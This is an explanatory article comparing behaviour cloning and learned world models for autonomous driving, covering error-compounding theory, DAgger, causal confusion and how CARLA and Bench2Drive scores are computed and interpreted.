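# World models and behaviour cloning in autonomous driving: which drives more reliably

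## Two ways to learn driving from recordings

A self-driving car needs a rule that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can write that rule by hand or let a neural network learn it from recordings of driving. In behaviour cloning, the network learns to copy what a driver did in each recorded situation. A world model is a network that learns to predict how the scene will change under each action the car might take, and engineers use its predictions to train, guide or test the network that drives. Most of the strongest systems use some of both, which makes the two approaches harder to compare.

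### Copying the expert

The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The observation, o, is what the car receives at one moment, including camera images, its own speed and often a route instruction. The action, a, is a steering and speed command, or a short planned path that a simpler controller follows. The policy learns from the recorded actions of a driver called the expert. On real roads the expert is a human. In a simulator it is often a strong program with privileged input, meaning exact information, such as the positions of all vehicles, that a real car would have to infer from its sensors.

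Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on pairs of observation and action. The policy π, with adjustable weights θ, assigns a probability to each action given the observation, and training looks for the weights that maximise

Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ; θ)

where the sum runs over all recorded moments t and aₜ is what the expert did at that moment. In words, training makes the expert's actual choices as probable as it can. If the policy outputs one steering value and treats the expert's deviations from it as bell-shaped noise of fixed width, the objective reduces to minimising the squared difference between the two steering values. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used exactly this squared error to train a steering network at the chip maker NVIDIA. Behaviour cloning is the simplest member of imitation learning, the wider family of methods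 that learn from an expert's driving.

The objective does not take the consequences of an action into account. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 20 metres behind another car at the same speed, when the lead car's brake lights come on. The cloned policy receives the image and gives braking a probability of, say, 90%, because the expert nearly always braked when the recorded images were similar. It does not calculate a stopping distance, unless estimating something like one helped the network match the expert during training. The network produces the action in one pass, so the method is fast and easy to run in a car.

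### Predicting what an action will do

A camera image holds far more numbers than a driving decision needs. An encoder, itself a neural network, compresses the recent observations into a latent state z, a short vector or grid of numbers:

zₜ = e(o₁, …, oₜ)

The world model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action:

zₜ₊₁ ~ p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The "~" means that the model assigns probabilities to a range of possible next states, since the lead car may brake harder or stop braking. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on simulating driving scenes, takes its definition of a world model from Dreamer, a series of systems that learn inside such models. Under this definition, the model uses past states and actions to predict the next state and estimate the reward. The reward is a number that rates how well things are going, for instance progress along the route minus a large penalty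 for a collision. The recording provides the correct answers for the states, because the next frame shows what happened.

The model produces an imagined rollout by repeatedly taking its own predictions as input. In the braking example, a planner can try three actions over five seconds if the lead car brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it stops and the model predicts this correctly. Holding speed ends in a collision after 2.8 seconds. Braking at 3 metres per second squared stops the car 5 metres behind the lead car. Braking at 6 metres per second squared stops it almost 24 metres behind, with a jolt for the passengers and for anyone following closely. A scoring rule that penalises collisions first and harsh braking second selects braking at 3 metres per second squared.

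These figures come from basic kinematics, which a learned model only approximates. The latent state z contains no labelled distances, so another small network has to estimate the reward or the collision risk from it. The choice also depends entirely on the forecast. If the model wrongly predicts that the lead car will slow at only 1 metre per second squared, holding speed looks safe for the whole five seconds, with 7.5 metres to spare.

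### Four uses of a world model

Choosing actions by rollout while the car drives is the use most people picture, and it is only one of four.

A world model can provide an extra training signal. The network learns to match the expert and also to predict its own latent features a moment later. Designers hope that a latent state good enough for prediction will contain the speeds and distances that driving requires. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, a survey by Zeng and Dong (2026), describes a system called LAW that predicts future scene features in this way. Designers can drop the predictor after training and keep only the improved policy.

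A world model can also be used to train a policy. The policy acts in rollouts that the model generates and improves by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a higher total reward, without crashing a real car. Think2Drive, another system in Zeng and Dong's survey, runs many such rollouts in parallel in a small latent space. Once trained, the policy need not look ahead. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes such policies as reactive, meaning that on the road they map current observations to actions, as a cloned policy does.

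The last use of a world model is as a test environment, where a finished policy drives and engineers count its mistakes. The same survey describes the difference between a world model that trains one policy and one that serves as a general simulator as "functional rather than architectural". Similar networks can do both jobs, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) examined learned traffic simulators with WOSAC, a standard benchmark for realistic traffic, and found that a model that scores well on it may still be a poor environment for training a policy.

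Many systems with a world model still learn to drive by imitation. MILE, for example, learns a latent world model and a policy together from recorded demonstrations. For such a system, comparing world models with cloning means asking what the learned dynamics add to cloning. The informative experiment is to train the same policy with and without those dynamics. Comparing two systems that also differ in their data, sensors and network size is much less informative.

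The word "latent" also causes confusion, because latent dynamics models and video generators can both predict in a compressed space. A latent dynamics model predicts latent states and doesn't need to produce images. Video generators such as GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, decode their predictions into images. Decoding takes computation, but it is necessary when the policy under test takes camera images as input. A latent dynamics model can leave out details such as the texture of trees, but it may also lose a distant pedestrian. The two categories overlap. DriveLaW, which Zeng and Dong also cover, passes the internal states of a video generator directly to a planner.

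### Why a recording is a poor examiner

The expert's actions determine every situation in a recording, but once the policy drives, its own actions determine what the cameras capture next. A small steering error puts the car half a metre off the lane centre, where the expert seldom drove. The policy has few examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. The difference between the situations in the training recordings and those the policy's own actions lead to is called covariate shift. Theorists have derived bounds on how fast the resulting errors can grow.

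Behaviour cloning is vulnerable to this problem because it is trained off-policy, using only recordings of other drivers. On-policy training uses situations that the policy's own actions have produced. Bojarski and colleagues found a partial remedy. They wrote that data from the human driver alone "is not sufficient", since the car would slowly drift off the road, so they added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views. They labelled each added image with a steering command that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

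World models have a related weakness because they must predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones. *ReSim* points out that nobody can collect a varied set of dangerous manoeuvres on real roads. A model trained only on recordings of careful drivers has little evidence about what happens when the car does not brake.

Covariate shift is also why the type of test matters so much. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording, which the output cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, and its actions affect what happens next. In the braking example, a policy might brake at the right strength but half a second late. At ten frames per second, that is only five wrong frames in an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the car travels an extra 7.5 metres, more than the 5 metres it had to spare, and hits the car in front. Zeng and Dong warn that better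 open-loop accuracy, or better-looking predictions, need not mean safer driving.

Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the environment responds to the car. Bojarski and colleagues replayed recorded video and warped each frame to show the road from wherever the network's steering would have put the car. They counted an intervention each time the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Each intervention counted as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90% autonomy. The other vehicles in the video could not react to the car, as they can in a full simulator. *CARLA* (2017) introduced the open-source urban driving simulator that most closed-loop research now uses. Its first experiments compared a hand-built modular system with one network trained by imitation and another trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes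 a field still in transition from open-loop to closed-loop evaluation. Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop, including NAVSIM. Its score, PDMS, rates a short planned path for safety, progress and comfort.

### The driving score

CARLA's main measure is the driving score: the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives each type of incident a factor, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. The factors multiply. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores

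1 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

or 42 points out of 100. The overall result is the average over all routes.

Multiplying the penalties meant that a bad policy could score more by stopping early. A policy that hits a vehicle in every tenth of the route scored 20 × 0.60², or 7.2 points, if it stopped for good after two tenths, but only 0.6 if it finished. CARLA reported that participants were ending their drives early on purpose, and it changed the rule in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the incident coefficients), with 0.70 for a vehicle collision and 0.40 for a red light. The bad policy now gets 8.3 points for stopping early and 12.5 for finishing. The car with one collision and one red light gets 100/2.1, or about 48 points, up from 42. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions, so a reader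 of published results has to check which rule a paper used.

### Early systems

Both ideas are older than the hardware that made them practical. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a network with 29 hidden units that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University, using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. It followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 artificial road images instead of human driving, and labelled each image with the curve that led back to the road centre. In his *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), the network learned from a person at the wheel in about five minutes and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau already saw that a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery, so he made 14 shifted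 and rotated copies of every image to supply the missing cases. A less foreseeable problem arose on a dirt road with a ditch on its right side, where the network learned to steer by the ditch and swerved from side to side when it drove back the other way. NVIDIA's 2016 network, a much larger descendant, had 250,000 weights and learned from about 72 hours of recorded driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads.

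On the prediction side, Nguyen and Widrow, in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems* (1990), taught a controller to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock. They first trained an "emulator" network to predict the truck's next position from its current position and the steering signal. They could then pass the error at the dock backwards through the emulator to work out how each earlier steering command should have differed, which is impossible with a real truck. Schmidhuber's *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) extended this approach to networks with memory. A model network predicts the controller's future inputs, including "pain" signals, and the controller is trained to reduce the predicted pain. Schmidhuber's retrospective *Deep Learning* (2019) dates planning several steps ahead with a world model to 1990 as well, although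 the idea drew wide attention only in 2018, after a toy racing car had learned to drive with one. Schmidhuber's 1990 paper also described the main hazard of training the controller and model together. An imperfect model gives the controller wrong corrections, and the controller may settle into repeating the same poor actions, so the model never receives the data that would improve it.

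## How small errors grow in a copied policy and in a predicted future

Suppose a cloned policy picks the expert's action in 999 of every 1,000 recorded situations. How well it drives still depends on what happens after the one wrong action, and recordings of the expert contain little information about that. A world model has a similar problem because each state it predicts becomes the input to its next prediction. Theorists have worked out how quickly errors can grow in both cases and when they stay small.

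### From one wrong decision to T squared

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound for cloning that grows with the square of the length of the task. A drive consists of T decisions. Each decision receives a penalty of 0 if all is well and up to 1 if something is wrong, such as the car being off the road. In the states the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with average probability e.

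Until its first wrong action, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. The car is therefore in a state that the expert would also have reached, and the error rate e applies. After the first wrong action, the car may be in a state that no recording contains, and nothing limits the error rate any more. In the worst case every remaining decision costs 1, which adds at most T. The probability that a first error happens at all is at most the sum of the error rates over the drive, or T × e. Multiplying the two gives

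extra cost ≤ T × (T × e) = T²e

In one minute of driving at 10 decisions a second, T is 600. With e = 0.001, the bound is 360, so the car could spend up to 360 of those decisions in trouble. If each error spoiled only one decision, the figure would be 0.6.

A policy reaches the full expected cost of 360 only if it makes all its errors on the first decision, getting that decision wrong 60% of the time, and the car never recovers. If the error rate is the same at every decision and the car still never recovers, the chance of at least one error in the minute is 45% and the expected cost is about 149, almost 250 times the additive figure. Beyond 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds, T²e is larger than T, the highest possible cost, so the bound is uninformative.

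How much of this applies to a real drive depends on how quickly the car recovers from a mistake. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, recommends treating T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake continues to have effects. If the car always returns to familiar states within three seconds, each departure affects at most 30 decisions, and the bound for the minute falls from 360 to 0.6 × 30, or 18.

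### Having the expert label the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) gave an early demonstration of the problem and a remedy using a racing game. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, they trained a controller to steer a kart around a track that floats in space, where a bad steering error ends in a fall. The controller learned from a human player and computed a weighted sum of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image five times a second. Extra laps of expert data did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. Bagnell says the cloned policy failed three or four times per lap. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its error on the training data, so overfitting was not the cause.

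The remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the policy drives. For each state the car reaches, the expert gives the correct action, but the car carries out the policy's action. The new states and labels are added to the old data, a new policy learns from all of it, and the process repeats. In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions, which keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with states that a better one would never visit.

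With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right up against obstacles because it had no examples of that position, and DAgger's later rounds added them.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards:

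extra cost ≤ u × T × e, plus a constant

If u is 5, the first term for the minute of driving is 3. Here e is the error rate in the states the learner visits, which is harder to keep low than the error rate on the expert's own course. If a wrong action leads to a crash that even the expert can't recover from, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is awkward to carry out on public roads. A half-trained policy has to drive, and its mistakes have to run on long enough to reach the states that need labels, which a safety driver is there to prevent. The expert also has to give a steering angle for every moment without the car responding to it, whereas people normally steer by watching the car's response. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider two substitutes: asking people to demonstrate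 recoveries, and computing recoveries with a planner in simulation. They call such methods fragile and expensive. DAgger itself is much easier in a simulator, because a program with privileged input can label any state without risk. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on planning with a driving world model, cite several CARLA policies trained this way.

### When a longer drive costs nothing extra

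For years, the quadratic bound was the main theoretical argument against plain cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found conditions under which the bound is far too pessimistic.

They consider the share of whole drives on which the policy departs from the expert at all, rather than counting a loss for every wrong decision. If the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, this share is the same whether the policy or the expert is driving, because both follow the same course until the first departure. The calculation therefore avoids the problem of unfamiliar states. A drive with a departure loses at most R, the largest total reward a drive can earn, so the average loss is at most R times the share of such drives, a bound that has no explicit factor of T.

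Training that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, the objective given in the previous section, keeps that share small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss compared with the expert ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded drives and N is the number of candidate policies from which training selects. Suppose a drive earns 1 if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, 14,000 recorded drives bring the policy within one percentage point of the expert's collision-free rate, whether a drive lasts a minute or an hour. The million is only for illustration, since a neural network has far more possible settings. If every decision earns up to 1, R grows with T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of its square.

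The result holds only if the expert's own policy is among the candidates. When none of them matches the expert exactly, the remaining mismatch can again be multiplied by both R and T. The result also requires the same network to make decisions throughout the drive, because a separate policy for each moment would need far more data. If the expert varies its actions in the same state and every decision earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² again, and no amount of interaction with the expert removes that worst case.

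Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with an expert and an imitator that shared a network design, so the imitator could match the expert exactly. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss. In a simple game where a car avoids obstacles to reach a goal, the loss rose only mildly. It rose more on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the expert's policy became more complex as the sequences got longer.

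### Why steering angles are harder to copy

Counting how often a policy departs from the expert doesn't work well for steering, because a steering angle is a continuous number. The network may output 2.31 degrees where the expert steered 2.30. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that n noise-free examples can bring a learner to within about 1/n of the right value while the chance of matching it exactly remains zero. Under a strict count, such a policy departs from the expert at the first decision of every drive. It makes more sense to measure the size of the error, but the result then depends on how much the system amplifies or shrinks small errors.

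They constructed systems in which small errors grow exponentially. A simplified version of their argument fits in one line. Let x be the deviation from the expert's course and u the policy's correction, and let the deviation change at every decision according to

next x = ±1.05x + u

The sign is fixed for a given system, but the learner does not know it. The expert holds x at zero, so its recordings look the same for either sign. Near zero, any smooth policy behaves like u = kx for some number k. Each decision then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or by k − 1.05, depending on the sign. Whatever the value of k, the deviation grows by at least 5% per decision in at least one of the two systems. After 100 decisions, or ten seconds of driving, it is more than 130 times as large.

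The full theorem applies even to stable systems, in which disturbances die out if nobody touches the controls. The worst-case error still grows by a factor of 1.05 per decision, up to a ceiling, for any smooth policy that reacts only to the current state and adds at most a fixed amount of random noise. This holds however the policy was trained, so learning a world model from the same recordings first would not help a policy of this kind. For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a factor of 2 per decision for every type of policy.

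Open-loop tests can be misleading. In their simulation of a difficult stable system, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. Random inputs did better than every learned policy.

Plain cloning works if the expert's recordings spread widely enough around its usual course, and the error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. A learner that knows the dynamics can also keep errors from compounding by ruling out policies that would destabilise the system.

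Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two ways of limiting error growth in a copied policy. In a stable system, the policy can output a short sequence of actions and carry out all of them before taking in a new observation. Disturbances then die out, and the total error stays within a constant factor of the error on the recordings, however long the task. Predicting a sequence but using only its first action does not give this protection. For systems that may be unstable, engineers can randomly disturb the expert's actions during recording and store the actions the expert intended. The data then contain recoveries after a single round of collection, without DAgger's repeated labelling. The data must also include some undisturbed drives, because the disturbances shift the course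 that the policy learns. On a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances worked about as well as more complex iterative methods.

### Which of these conditions a car meets

Driving meets some of the conditions for slow error growth. One network makes every decision, and a collision can be counted once per drive. But a policy that works from camera images can't always match an expert that reads exact positions from the simulator, and human drivers don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Steering and speed are also continuous unless designers limit the policy to a fixed set of commands or paths. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, even the error from rounding to such a set can grow exponentially.

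Stability depends on what the policy controls. At 15 metres per second, a car with straight wheels and a heading one degree off drifts another 26 centimetres sideways every second. The error grows steadily, but much more slowly than in the constructed systems. If the policy instead outputs a short path and a separate controller keeps the car on it, small position errors die out. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about robot arms with position controllers. However, a car can't follow its path for long without fresh observations, because the car ahead may brake.

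The exponential results also describe worst cases. They prove that some systems behave this way, but nobody has shown that a car in traffic does. On the other hand, all these theorems assume that the policy has the complete state of the system, which a real car never has. I would put more weight on the role of states away from the expert's course, which the theorems have in common, than on any particular growth rate.

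### The same arithmetic inside a world model

World models have their own quadratic bound, the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory. It compares the total reward of one policy in the model with its total reward in reality. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most e, whichever group of possible states one adds up. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The imagined and the real drive begin in the same state, and at each step the chance that they separate is at most e. After t steps they have separated with a probability of at most t × e, and from then on their rewards can differ by as much as 1 per step. Over H steps the gap is therefore at most

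e + 2e + 3e + … + He = e × H(H + 1)/2

which is roughly half the square of the horizon times e. For e = 0.001 and an imagined minute of 600 steps, the gap can reach 180 out of 600. Designers often give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a factor γ below 1 for each step. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), and the bound becomes γe/(1 − γ)², so the square remains.

A planner that predicts three seconds at a time has a much smaller bound, about 0.47 out of 30. It also starts each rollout from new sensor data, so an error in one predicted state does not carry over into the next plan. However, a flaw in the model can affect every plan. If the model always underestimates how hard lead cars brake, each new plan repeats that mistake, and the car has slightly less room to stop each time.

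In this form the lemma compares the probabilities of exact states, which is as strict for positions in metres as counting departures was for steering angles. Measuring errors as distances shows more clearly how they can grow. Suppose every step adds a new position error of 5 centimetres. After 30 steps, the total error is at most 48 centimetres if the dynamics shrink existing errors by 10% per step. It can reach 1.5 metres if they leave existing errors unchanged, and 3.3 metres if they increase them by 5% per step.

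The lemma uses the model's error on the actions of the new policy, which may brake a second later than any recorded driver did. Engineers usually measure the error on held-out recordings, which contain only the recorded drivers' actions. The result is covariate shift again, now in the predictor's inputs.

### The best-looking of a hundred futures

The simulation lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. A planner chooses by comparing predictions, which introduces another error. Suppose it compares 100 manoeuvres, each truly worth 10 points, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. On average, the chosen manoeuvre therefore appears to be worth about 15 points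 when it is actually worth 10. Searching 1,000 such manoeuvres would raise the apparent value to about 16.5 without improving the drive.

This does no damage so far because all the manoeuvres are equally good, but it does when the model is less accurate for unfamiliar manoeuvres. Suppose 90 candidates resemble recorded driving and are worth 10 points each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The other ten are unfamiliar and worth 7 points each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 4. On average, the highest estimate is about 11.2 among the familiar candidates and about 13.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar manoeuvre about four times in five, and loses three points each time it does.

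Qu and colleagues focus on this difficulty. A planner that stays within the coverage of the training data can hardly improve on the driving in that data, and one that searches beyond it tends to choose manoeuvres that the model scores too highly. They also derive a formal bound on the loss. Training a policy in imagined rollouts has the same weakness, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the model scores highly. A cloned policy does not search, so it avoids this error but also cannot find a better action than the expert's.

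The usual remedies keep the planner or policy close to situations the model predicts well. Short rollouts, which Qu and colleagues credit to Janner et al. (2019), begin at real recorded states and stop after a few steps. Cutting the rollout from 30 steps to 10 reduces the bound in the simulation lemma from 0.47 to 0.055. But a one-second rollout would end before the collision in the earlier braking example, which came after 2.8 seconds, so the planner would have to rely on a separate estimate of what comes later.

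An ensemble, an approach traced to Chua and co-authors in 2018, is a set of separately trained models. If five models make independent errors, averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 2 points to 0.9 and the overrating in the first example from 5 points to 2.2. Strong disagreement among the models is also a sign that a prediction is doubtful. But models trained on the same recordings lack the same cases, so they can all be wrong in the same direction.

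An uncertainty penalty, such as that of Yu and co-authors (2020), lowers a candidate's score more when the estimated error is larger. In the example with unfamiliar manoeuvres, subtracting two standard deviations from every score reduces the share of bad choices from four in five to about one in forty. The same penalty would usually also reject an unfamiliar manoeuvre that was truly worth 12. Qu and colleagues raise this objection to the whole group of remedies, arguing that they give up improvements that lie outside the data.

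### What the training data have to contain

Neither behaviour cloning nor prediction prevents errors from compounding by itself. In both, how much errors compound depends on whether training covers the states the car will reach when the policy is driving. The two methods differ in the kind of data that can provide this coverage.

Training a cloned policy to handle off-course states requires an expert to supply the right action for each one. Training a world model requires only a record of what happened next, which any driver's recording contains. If a bad driver in a simulator brakes too late and crashes, a world model can learn from the recording what late braking leads to, whereas a policy cloned from it would learn to brake late. This is an advantage for prediction, but only where recordings of bad driving exist.

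In the system with the unknown sign, a single recorded step that starts at x = 0.1 is enough to learn the sign, while a million more recordings at x = 0 would help neither a world model nor a cloned policy. With no correction, x goes from 0.1 to either 0.105 or −0.105, so a world model can learn the sign from that step regardless of who was driving. A cloned policy can learn it from the expert's correction at the same point.

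## Behaviour cloning at its strongest

A cloned policy can fail even in a situation that the recordings cover thoroughly, such as waiting at a red light. Suppose the expert waits 30 seconds and then drives off, and the recording has ten frames per second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the expert's next action is to stay still. A policy that stays still whenever its speed is zero therefore matches the expert in 99.7% of the frames without using the colour of the light, but on the road it would never move again once it had stopped.

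### Copying the wrong cue

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem and measured it in CARLA. Their policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a turn instruction, and it learned from an expert program with privileged access to the simulator's state. Their NoCrash test consisted of 25 trips at each of three traffic levels. A trip failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. After training on ten hours of recordings, the best policy completed 97% of trips in the training town with empty roads and 42% in dense traffic. In a new town with new weather, it completed 90% with empty roads and 24% in dense traffic.

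More recordings often made the policy worse. Ten hours gave better results on most tests than 50 or 100, and with more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still. The training town had only 2.9 kilometres of road, so extra hours added little variety. Codevilla and colleagues partly fixed the stalling by making the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, which helps it learn visual cues for moving or stopping, such as a free road or a traffic light. In the new town, the completion rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, although some cars still got stuck. The random seed used in training also affected the results. Of two policies that differed only in their seed, one hit more vehicles and the other often stopped for no reason.

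The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy bases its action on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a policy can match the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

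The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way, because drivers mostly continue what they were doing a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and co-authors in the video game GTA V, which compared two policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted the expert's held-out actions better, so it would have scored higher in an open-loop test. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance of the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other.

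To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then searched for the right subset by letting the policy drive and comparing the rewards, or by asking the expert about states where the subsets led to different actions. Both searches need more than recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a remedy that needs only recordings, but only for policies that repeat their previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or costly expert help during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

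### Inventing the mistakes that experts do not make

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Waymo, reports that plain cloning was not enough even with 30 million examples of real driving, about 60 days' worth. The network had an easier task because a separate perception system turned the sensor data into a top-down drawing of the road, with a box for each vehicle, and a controller followed the path that the network produced. The cloned policy still got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have edged past.

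To remedy this, they added mistakes to the recordings. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point, so that the network could learn to return to its lane. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

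Some of the altered paths ran off the road or through other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues kept them and added penalties to the training objective, including one for any overlap between the car's predicted position and another object. This let the network learn to avoid collisions, although the recordings contained none. They also deleted the car's past positions in half of the examples, because otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down.

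The resulting policy drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. It used neither a world model nor reinforcement learning, but the added penalties meant it was no longer pure cloning. The top-down drawing made the method practical, because moving a box in a drawing is much easier than producing the camera image from a position the car was never in. Bansal and colleagues expected that highly interactive manoeuvres such as merging might still need reinforcement learning.

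### What a Bench2Drive score measures

Most of the recent imitation policies for CARLA are evaluated on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the official training set as 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips, covering 44 types of situation and 23 weather conditions in 12 towns. The test uses the same towns and types of situation, so it mainly measures driving under familiar conditions. Bench2Drive reports a driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes the car completes without any infraction.

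The success rate is stricter than the driving score. A car that completes every route but hits another vehicle on one in four has a driving score of 90 and a success rate of 75%.

Scores around 50 mean very little. For *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that ignores all sensors and follows the route at a constant 5 metres per second. It scored 48.6 on a ten-route subset, where the widely cited imitation networks UniAD and VAD scored 53.4 and 52.4. Of the eight models in the study, only UniAD and VAD use the benchmark's default controller to follow their planned paths. The study found that this controller often overrode a network's steering and steered towards the next point on the route instead. Without the override, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed.

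*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many older policies on the benchmark learned from Think2Drive, whereas newer ones learn from PDM-Lite, a much stronger rule-based expert. Part of the improvement in imitation scores therefore comes from using demonstrations from a stronger expert.

### An expert that knows only what the learner can see

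The two leading policies of 2024 and 2025 were trained on PDM-Lite's driving. TransFuser++ combines camera images with lidar, which measures distances by laser. *SimLingo* (2025) describes a vision-language model that drives from camera images alone and can also answer questions and follow instructions in words. Both policies output the path separately from the speed. If a policy outputs only the car's positions at fixed future times, those positions are all the same when the car is stationary, so they don't show where the road leads. SimLingo outputs one set of points at equal distances for the path and another at equal time intervals for the speed.

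Both policies scored about 85 on Bench2Drive, while the expert, PDM-Lite, scored 97. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause of this gap in the expert. PDM-Lite has the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, including those the learner's cameras can't see. When it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, nothing in the learner's image explains the braking, and the learner may associate it with an irrelevant detail. PDM-Lite also has exact speeds, so it can safely drive through gaps that are too tight for a policy that has to estimate speeds.

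Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert to drive using roughly the information available to the learner. The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera view. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning across it. It drove about as well as the old expert. They trained the same TransFuser++ network on the same amount of data from the new expert. On Longest6 v2, a CARLA test with 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, the network's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

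Nguyen and colleagues also changed how the learner receives its route. The old network received one target point late in its calculation, in a small module that produced the path. It tended to steer straight for this point, even when an obstacle was in the way. They removed the module and fed in the target point together with the features of the scene, which raised the Longest6 v2 score to 40.7. Giving the network the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1, and the Bench2Drive score reached 89.3. The changes also made the car stray from its route more often, because heading for the target point had also been how it got back.

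The final version, TransFuser v6, had 73 hours of recordings instead of 40, more varied conditions, more sensors and a larger image network. Nguyen and colleagues report these scores:

| Driver | Input | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate | Longest6 v2 driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | cameras | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 |
| SimLingo | camera | 85.1 | 67.2% | 22 |
| TransFuser++ | cameras, lidar | 83.5 | 67.3% | 23 |
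| TransFuser v6 | cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| TransFuser v6, best version | cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 |
| PDM-Lite (expert) | exact positions | 97.0 | 92.3% | 73 |
| LEAD (expert) | exact positions, restricted | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |

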